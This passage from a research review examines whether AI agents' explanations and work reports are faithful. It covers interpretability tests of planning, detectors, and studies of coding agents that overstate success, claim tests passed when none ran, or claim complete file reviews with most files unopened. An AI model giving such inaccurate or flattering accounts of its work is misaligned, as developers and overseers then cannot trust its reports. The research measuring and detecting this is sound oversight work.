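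These controls provide good evidence that the shared features help produce the answer. Wang and colleagues also treat a large Δ*p* as a sign of a faithful chain of thought, which is harder to accept because the measure never compares the features with the chain's text. In the cases they read closely, some influential features corresponded to nothing in the text, and some of the text had no counterpart among the most active features. A chain could mention none of the influential concepts and still get a high score. The researchers also kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the chain, so the results provide little evidence about problems that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning.

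### Looking for a plan inside the model

Explanations of plans often refer to later steps. If the delivery agent says that it drove to C to collect a second parcel, the explanation is faithful only if the plan to collect that parcel influenced the decision to drive there. To check this, an evaluator would have to find a representation of the later step inside the model before the agent takes that step.

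In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. The model's internal representation of a future word must cause it to write that word, and must also cause it to write something beforehand that prepares for that word. Being able to predict the step from the activations isn't enough to show planning. They point out that a probe could forecast the output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although such a model needs no plan.

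Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes planned its rhymes in advance when it wrote couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word at the same point in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may sometimes have improvised.

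Smaller models plan less. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an". Removing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, which is evidence of planning, though only one word ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered 23 models towards a particular noun and found that the article before it also changed to match. In couplets, the larger Qwen models often took up a new rhyme when the researchers inserted one, but the words leading up to it fit it no better than those in the original line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised the same kind of couplet.

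### Agents that take several steps

Research on agents has mostly used small artificial worlds. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues trained probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a grid. A probe could predict the model's next move, out of four possible moves, 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The activations also held some coarser information about later moves. These results are evidence that the activations contained this information, but not that the model used it to choose its moves.

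In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened by interrupting the same model's reasoning at many points and making it choose a move immediately. The model's task was to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. The forced choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, the forced choice almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the later text therefore came after the choice had settled, even though the model appeared to be still deciding.

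The text still influenced the decision. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations worked far less well. Okcu and colleagues chose a place in the network from which they could predict how settled the decision was. Pushing the activations there towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random push did. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. They note that the model may still use the information they found, since their edits may have been the wrong ones.

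Researchers also asked the model about its surroundings at different points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its answers about the current state switching between right and wrong. This suggests that if the model had explained a change of direction by saying it had just noticed a wall, the explanation would seldom have been true. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall was in its path but still moved into it.

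Even this study is not really evidence about long plans, because at every step the model received a fresh picture of the grid and no record of its earlier moves. The study therefore consists of 3,194 separate decisions. The other results in this section each concern a single sum, fact, category or line of verse. None of these studies tracks an intention across tool calls, which an evaluator would need to do to check why an agent spent an hour editing software in a certain way.

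### What the tests can miss

The map of the network is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding what the method reveals takes a few hours of human work even for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent's history can be many thousands of words long.

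One gap is that the method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to and doesn't explain why it attends to them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, they could see that the model wrote "B" because B was the label of the correct option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct. An agent choosing from a list of roads faces a similar question, so a trace might not show why it chose a particular road.

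An evaluator can also miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. Suppose the direct road's length and its place on the list would each be enough to make the agent choose it. Removing either one leaves the choice unchanged, so an evaluator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. The deletion test for plans failed in the same way when boiling the water and microwaving the cup were each enough to heat the water. Such parallel paths are common in language models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path went through Texas to Austin and another went straight from Dallas to Austin. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, so the path through Texas mattered, but a weaker intervention might not have shown this.

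Even a complete map of a model's computation would allow more than one correct description. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes addition in a language model as a set of smaller sums on circles, like the hours on a clock. For 6 + 8, the model works out separately that the last digit is 4, that the remainder after division by 5 is 4 and that the total is even. Ameisen and colleagues discuss a similar "clock" account and regard their own features as rough and precise versions of the same method. The explanations "I combined a rough estimate with the last digit", "I added several remainders" and "I added the two numbers" could therefore all be true of one calculation. An evaluator has to decide how detailed an explanation is meant to be before calling it false. The account with the carried 1 is false because it describes particular intermediate steps that the model did not take.

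The most practical obstacle is access to the model's activations, which all these tests need and the developers of closed models rarely share. Anthropic can examine Claude, but independent researchers mostly work on open models, such as the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in the studies above. Hanna and Ameisen add that few transcoders are publicly available for large models, so outsiders may be unable to run the tests even when a model's weights are open.

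### What a match or a mismatch establishes

The conclusion an evaluator can draw depends on the kind of test as well as its result.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The cited concept is present in the activations | The model had this information when it chose | Whether the choice depended on it |
| Removing the cited concept changes the choice, and a random removal of the same size does not | The concept helped to cause this choice | Whether the explanation omits other causes, and whether the model would choose the same way next time |
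| The evaluator can't find the cited concept, or removing it has no effect | Very little without other evidence | Whether the search missed it or another path stood in for it |
| Changing a factor that the explanation omits changes the choice as predicted | The explanation is incomplete | Whether the cited reason also mattered |

A mismatch is therefore the strongest evidence against an explanation when the evaluator has found what the model did instead. The evidence in the addition case is fairly strong, because the researchers found another method and could change the answer by interfering with it. The model might still have a carrying step in a part of the network they couldn't see, but it doesn't need one to produce the answer. The missing middle steps in NeuroFaith are weaker evidence, because the researchers inferred a shortcut mainly from not finding the expected name.

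## Agents' reports of what they did

Anyone with the log can check an agent's report of what it did, but checking its explanation of why it did it takes experiments or access to the model's activations.

A work report can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a delivery log reads "load at A, drive A to C, drive C to A, drive A to B, unload at B".

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The report leaves out something in the log | The agent doesn't mention the trip to C and back |
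| Unsupported claim | The records neither establish the claim nor contradict it | "The parcel arrived undamaged", when no entry shows an inspection |
| False claim | The records contradict the claim | "I checked the roads before leaving", when a complete log has no such check |

The last verdict requires a complete log. If the harness fails to record some actions, a missing entry makes the claim about the roads unsupported rather than false. An unsupported claim can also be true, since the parcel may well be fine.

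### Logs from real coding sessions

Most evidence from ordinary use comes from programmers, because their tools keep detailed logs and some programmers publish them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of coding sessions from public repositories whose developers installed a logging program and agreed to share the logs. Each session contains the developer's prompts, the agent's messages and its tool calls. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Anthropic's Claude Code. The collection over-represents early adopters, contains no private company code, and may miss work that developers abandoned before saving it to the repository.

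In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. A developer who works this way may know little about the changes beyond what the agent wrote in its final message.

### How much of the log a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release of SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They had a language model split each final message into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Their omission score is the share of actions left without a match:

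omission = 1 − (matched actions / all actions)

If the delivery agent reports only "I loaded the parcel and unloaded it at B", two of the five actions have a match in the report, so omission is 0.6.

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the average omission score was 0.906, meaning that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of the omission is due to how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Even if each of the four claims matched a different action, the report would leave out 55 of the 59 actions, for an omission score of 0.93. A claim such as "I updated all twelve files" also counts as mentioning at most one action.

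A high omission score is also a poor predictor of bad work. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

The second measure was *recoverability*. A model read only the report and listed the actions it implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and executing. The researchers compared this list with the log using F1, which combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of logged actions that are listed. The average F1 was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. This is a loose reading of F1, because a model that listed seven of 59 actions, all correctly, would score 0.21 after recovering only 12% of the log.

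### Whether reports drift back to the plan

An agent that abandons its plan might still report that it followed it. To test for this, the researchers turned the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* into sequences of action types. They compared two sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of items that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

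repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

The vertical bars give the length of a sequence. Divergence is 0 when the agent carried out every planned step in order. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

| Record | Text or events | Action types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "I'll read the settings, edit the code and run the tests" | Read, write, execute |
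| Log | Two files read and two edits made, in turn | Read, write, read, write |
| Report | "I edited the code and ran the tests" | Write, execute |

The plan and the log share "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. The whole report fits the plan, but only "write" fits the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2, or 1/2.

Repair was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, and its median was zero, so reports did not generally fit the plan better. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when the agent has departed from it.

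Part of that correlation is built into the definitions. When divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in order within the log, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Repair then can't be positive, whatever the agent writes. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for every session:

repair ≤ divergence × |*P*| / |*R*|

Only planned steps missing from the log can make a report fit the plan better. There are |*P*| × divergence such steps, which limits the improvement. In the example, this ceiling is 1/3 × 3/2, or 1/2, and the report reaches it. The ceiling rises with divergence, which would raise the correlation even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. The researchers found that the correlation remained when they controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that control does not remove the ceiling.

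The way they assigned action types could add to the correlation. They classified plan steps and claims by their wording, but tool calls by the tool and command. Suppose an agent plans to "look through the tests", searches them with a shell command, and reports that it "looked through the tests". The plan and the report may both count as reading while the logged command counts as executing. Divergence and repair would then both be 1, although the report is accurate.

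A fairer test would pair each plan and log with a report of the same length from another session and measure how much of the correlation remained. Some real drift is possible, because where divergence was highest, most reports fitted the plan better than the log, and the ceiling alone doesn't make that result inevitable.

Agents dropped 27.7% of their planned steps on average, but diverging from the plan did not predict whether the developer later had to change the code.

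### A claim checker that failed its test

Omission and repair don't show whether a claim is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command, and had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge the claims the rules couldn't match. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
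|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the person agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Two judges who accepted claims as often as these two would agree on about 45% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

This is very low, and the errors mostly favoured the agent. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected seven that the person accepted. One claim that failed the check by hand was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push.

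The researchers therefore treat the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support only as a probable underestimate.

### How often reports contain a wrong claim

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used human annotation to estimate how often coding agents' reports contain false or unsupported claims. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, took one report from each where possible, and kept the 435 that were within the study's scope. One researcher compared every checkable claim with the records that preceded the report, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). They call such reports "unfaithful", which here refers to how a report describes the agent's work, not the agent's reasons for acting.

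The published scores for the 2,356 claims used to test a detector imply that 484, or 21%, were false or unsupported. The average report had about six of these claims. If the errors fell at random, roughly 70% of reports would contain at least one. Most reports had none, while 57 had three or more, which suggests that errors cluster.

To study the kinds of error, Yang and colleagues started from a different set of cases, collected for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Tang, Chen and colleagues had searched 20,574 coding sessions, including an early part of SWE-chat, for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent. That share grew over time, but objections of all kinds became rarer per message. The growth was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line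 sessions alone, so a shift towards command-line tools, where the share is higher, may explain part of it.

From these episodes, Yang and colleagues kept the ones in which the agent admitted the error after the user challenged it. They could classify 339 claims.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the work to the wrong place |
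| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating the cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent placed a new fix in a batch of changes that had closed an hour earlier |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds. Agents that made a wrong claim had often done real work too. For example, the 225 tests did pass, so an evaluator who looked only for signs of genuine effort would have found plenty.

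These cases are good evidence that each kind of error occurs, but not of how common each kind is. A claim enters the collection only if a user notices the problem and objects, and the agent then concedes. Suppose agents make 100 false claims that a feature works and 100 false claims about the cause of a bug. Users soon discover a broken feature, so they might challenge 60 of the first group but only ten of the second. If the agents conceded every time, overstated success would make up 86% of the admitted cases but only half of the actual errors. The researchers also set aside another 56 admitted claims because they could not settle them from the records, so the collection also favours well-documented kinds of error.

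Correcting the admitted errors took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

### Automatic detection

Yang and colleagues used the four kinds of error to write instructions for a detector. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and checks each claim against the session's records. They compared it with the same model given a single request to find unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from their published scores.

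| Method | Wrong claims flagged (of 484) | Sound claims flagged (of 1,872) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 421 | 42 | 93.06% |
| Single request | 289 | 78 | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wrong and sound claims. Most claims are sound and easier to classify, so the counts are more useful than the 93%. The detector flagged 87% of the wrong claims, and about one in eleven of the claims it flagged was sound. The single request didn't include an instruction to examine every claim, which may explain much of the difference. The study doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of the four categories.

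Earlier attempts with language models did much worse. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but it can only mark a run as suspicious, not identify the false claim. These results don't conflict with GPT-6 Astra's, because Astra is a far stronger model and checked specific claims instead of grading a whole run.

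### File reviews that agents did not finish

Researchers in a field study have to work out afterwards what each claim meant and whether the records contradict it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by testing one claim that a program can check, that the agent read every file it had to review.

The experiment used five jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security faults and checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job covered between 100 and 519 files, few enough for the commercial models to take in at once. Each agent was told to explain the scope of its review. A file counted as opened if the agent or one of its *subagents*, the helper agents it can delegate work to, received even one line found only in that file. Twelve models made 1,140 runs.

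| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed files and did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's final account was misleading because it either claimed full coverage or did not mention the unopened files. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported reading them all in full.

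A program measured which files the agents had opened, but a language model judged whether each account disclosed the gap. The model gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of cases, so its judgments were mostly consistent, though not necessarily correct.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was partial.

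In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading accounts rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. A user would still be better off with delegation, because the number of misleading accounts fell from 276 to 183.

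These rates do not describe file reviews in general. The researchers made the jobs large and spread the evidence across many files because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour. Several of the developers have since released newer models.

A small result from another test suggests that agents' admissions of incomplete work deserve more trust than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked the final reports of agents that build other agents against records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

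### What reports leave unsaid

An agent's report can leave its reader badly informed even if it contains no false claims. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much a reader could learn about a software repair from the agent's reports alone. Agents worked on 37 repairs in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. A language model wrote questions from the full record of each stage, such as which test scripts the agent created and what each did. The same model then tried to answer 4,799 of these questions from different material.

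| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including reasoning and tool output | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, asked directly | 93.6% |

The agents could supply almost all of this information on request, but a user has to know what to ask. In one repair, the agent discovered that, with certain custom user accounts, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices. Its progress reports did not explain when this would happen. Even at the end of the 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, readers scored 57.1% from the reports, compared with 91.9% from the full record.

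Two people examined a sample of the missing information and estimated that 55% and 59% of it concerned things the agent had mentioned without enough detail. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact did not improve the reader's answers, but adding the specific evidence raised the score by 19 points. A count of mentioned actions, like the one Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, can therefore overstate what a reader learns. Such a count can also understate it, since the reader could answer about half of the questions from the reports in this study, far more than a 9.4% mention rate would suggest.

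The reports' length was only part of the problem. A model with access to the full record rewrote them at about the same total length, and the score on a subset of the data rose from 67% to 75%.

Questions drawn from an execution record may focus on details that no supervisor needs. Xu and colleagues therefore had two models select the questions relevant to a supervisor's decisions, and found a gap of 36 points on those that both models selected. No human supervisors took part, so it is unknown how often the missing details would have changed a real decision.

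### Why the rates don't combine

The studies of wrong and misleading claims produce rates from about a fifth to four fifths, mainly because they count different things.

| Study | Setting | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Field | Developers' objections that involved an inaccurate report | 22.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Field | Sampled reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
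| Advani | Laboratory | Failed customer-service runs that ended in a claim of success | 35.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Laboratory | Incomplete file reviews with a misleading account | 80.4% |

False reports can seem much more or less common depending on the denominator. The 616 false claims of success in Advani's study are 35.6% of the failed runs but 6.2% of all 9,876 runs. The misleading file reviews are 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all reviews.

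The numerators differ as well. Yang and colleagues counted a report if it contained any wrong claim, even a miscounted list in an otherwise successful job. Advani counted only claims of success after a failure. Smyth and colleagues included failures to mention a gap, which the other two did not. The two field studies share some sessions, so they are not independent.

How often agents falsely claim success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. In Advani's data, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result. On another benchmark, which uses everyday apps, the rate was 75.8% of failed runs, but the models were as old as GPT-4-Turbo and the count covered only agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. An organisation that wants a rate for its own agents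 would do better to check a sample of their reports against its logs.

### When an omission misleads

A summary has to leave things out, and what it can leave out depends on the reader. Few readers want a 59-line account of a 59-step session. A customer expecting a parcel doesn't need to know about gear changes, or about the detour through C if the parcel arrived on time. The depot manager who pays for fuel would want to know about the detour, though.

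A useful way to judge an omission is to ask whether the missing fact would change what the reader does next. A test failure that the agent later fixed usually would not, but one that it worked around might. The server error after a password change clearly would, because a developer who knew about it might delay the release.

The wording around an omission can also mislead readers. In one file review, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and traced a long list of functions. Every number was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of the files, and most readers would assume that it had. In another review, Claude Opus 5 named the 74 proofs it had read line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap". Claude also left most of its steps out of its report, as GPT-5.6-terra had, but its readers knew what still needed checking.

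This makes reports hard to score. If an evaluator penalises only false claims, an agent can earn full marks by writing "I made some changes". Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so cautious that it hides progress. A good method should score the accurate one highest.

### Linking claims to log entries

Several groups propose attaching the evidence to each claim. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a program that runs beside a coding agent and maps each claim in the final report to the commands, files and tests behind it. A reviewer who reads "the tests pass" can open the test run itself. The log entries come directly from the session, but a language model draws the links between them. Kim and colleagues warn that these links can be incomplete or wrong, so they keep the original entries visible.

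A claim can be securely linked to a record that doesn't support it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, use digital fingerprints to tie a claim to the exact run and source it came from. Their system caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap in a claim, source or log from somewhere else. But it accepted all 16 claims that they wrote to defeat its simple word-matching test of support. They therefore treat a record's integrity and its support for a claim separately. The system also depends on the software that makes the record to log events correctly, because a fingerprint can reveal that someone changed an entry later, but not that the entry was wrong from the start.

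A record of the work is not enough to support a claim about its outcome. "I edited the file" corresponds to one action, but "the bug is fixed" requires a test of the fix under the right conditions. One agent in the SWE-chat data tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should start normally. The plugin froze on the user's next attempt. A link to the test would have shown that it ran and that it used a stand-in, but someone would still have had to recognise that a stand-in was not enough.

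Links that start from claims can't reveal what the agent never mentioned. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that to find these omissions, an evaluator also needs a fixed set of items that the report should cover. In the file reviews, this was the list of files. An open-ended request such as "improve this program" comes with no such list.

Checking a claim that something did not happen requires the whole log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept "I did not modify the settings" if no log entry mentions the settings file. However, an agent can change the file by running a script without naming the file in the command, and Kim and colleagues note that their live recording may miss some kinds of tool call. Comparing the file before and after the session would be more reliable than searching the log.

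## Whether an unchecked explanation counts as evidence

Few users can plant hints or inspect a model's activations, so most of them read an agent's explanation of its reasons and simply accept or reject it. The case for accepting a satisfactory one has four premises:

1. The agent that acted also wrote the explanation.
2. An agent has better access to its own reasons than an observer has.
3. A coherent account that fits the agent's actions is probably true.
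4. Readers can usually notice when an account is not true.

If all four hold, a satisfactory explanation is good evidence that the agent acted for the reasons it gives, even if nobody tests it. People rely on much the same argument when a colleague explains a decision.

An explanation usually comes from the model that acted, though a visible trace may be another model's summary and a main agent may explain what a subagent did. But coming from the same model doesn't establish much about whether the explanation is accurate. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model explains its answer by the same kind of prediction that produced the answer, without information about how it made the first prediction. If so, having written the answer gives the model no advantage in explaining it.

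### Do models know their own reasons?

Philosophers say people have *privileged access* to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without observing your behaviour, while other people have to go by what you say and do. A language model would have privileged access if it had information about itself that another model couldn't work out from the same public evidence.

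In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model knows more about its own behaviour than it could learn from examples of that behaviour. They asked models to predict their own answers, for instance what the second character would be if they were asked to complete a certain sentence. They then had the model complete the sentence and compared the result with its prediction. They trained each model on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, and trained a different model on the same examples. If the examples were the only source of knowledge, the first model should have had no consistent advantage over the second in predicting the first model's behaviour.

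| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was more capable. Giving GPT-4o more training data barely improved its predictions of Llama. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the researchers had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

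This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but knowing what you would do is different from knowing why. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the second character. The delivery agent could use the same method to predict that it would take the direct road, yet not know whether the road's length or its place on the list determined the choice.

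Another of their tests comes closer to reasons because it concerns what influences a model's answer. They asked for predictions of whether a model would change its answer when a user said "Are you sure?" Llama correctly predicted its own response 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage. The models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Before the special training, even GPT-4o did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

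Later evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Binder and colleagues' result with a study by Song and colleagues, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that Song and colleagues could largely explain any apparent advantage by similarity. A model resembles itself more than it resembles other models, so its judgments will match its own probabilities best even if it has no special access to them. In another study, a model estimated its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that a different model could estimate it equally well from the same text.

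The best positive evidence comes from *concept injection*, a method that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used in 2025. Researchers add a pattern to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses Lindsey's four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, it must change if the internal state changes, and the model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than a direct translation of the state into words. The study changed hidden states without changing the visible text, and found internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and where it locates it.

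So a model's report can depend on its internal state. But researchers can verify much more easily that a model has detected a pattern they planted than that it has identified what determined an ordinary choice. Detecting the pattern may also be much easier for the model. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The evidence that agents have such access to the reasons for their actions is weaker still.

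### Coherence and the pull of a good story

Checking that an explanation fits the agent's actions rules out some explanations. An agent can't have taken the road through C to avoid traffic if the log shows that it took the direct road. But the log fits equally well whether the agent chose the direct road because it was the shortest or because it was first on the list. A good fit is evidence that an explanation is true only if agents are more likely to give the true explanation than a false one that fits. An agent that gives whatever explanation suits the situation will give one that fits whether or not it is true.

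*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) tested how much models' self-reports depend on the wording of a situation. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error. With each tool call, they had to describe their current state and rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Some runs included a tool described as resetting the model's "internal processing state" and relieving strain, while others included a neutral tool for checking the system's status. Neither tool affected the task, and none of the 200 runs succeeded.

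| Model | Change in reported strain after the "relief" tool | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Overall, reported strain fell by 1.17 points after the relief tool. This was 0.87 points more than after the neutral tool, and that difference is the better estimate of the wording's effect. In one run, Claude went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic" although its task was as hopeless as before. Most of the effect came from the tool's description rather than the message it returned.

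The models may have lowered their ratings because they had received a message that their state was back to baseline, which would be a reasonable response even though the message was false. Szeider also compares the tool to a placebo. A sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the patient who then reports less pain is telling the truth. The description may likewise have changed the models' internal state. To test the simplest version of this objection, Szeider told the models that such wording was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. Gemini and Grok still reported less strain after using the tool, while Claude stopped using it altogether.

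However they are interpreted, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about the reasons models give for their actions, because nobody asked the models why they acted as they did. A closer test would be to rename the direct road "Express Road" without changing its length, and see whether the agent begins to cite speed while making the same choices as before.

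### What readers notice

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell from a reasoning trace which steps mattered. To measure a step's actual importance, they cut the trace off just before the step and had the model finish it 50 times, then did the same from just after the step. The importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer:

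importance = *p*(original answer, with the step) − *p*(original answer, without the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake. It first checked the problem's setup, which had no effect. It then checked a point's coordinates, which uncovered a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. The sentences introducing the two checks look almost equally important.

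The readers in this study were language models. In the main set of mathematics problems, only 1.8% of the steps changed the probability by a clear margin, and the best untrained judge scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task did better, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% really were important in those traces, compared with 8% to 16% in traces that ended in a right answer. An evaluator is therefore less able to identify the important steps in a successful run than in a failed one.

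This measure of importance is unusual because it gives zero to any step the model was certain to take, even if the answer depends on that step. A judge could therefore follow the argument perfectly and still fail to identify the steps that score highly. The judges were also fairly small models, and most of the traces came from a very small one, so stronger judges might do better.

People have trouble too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

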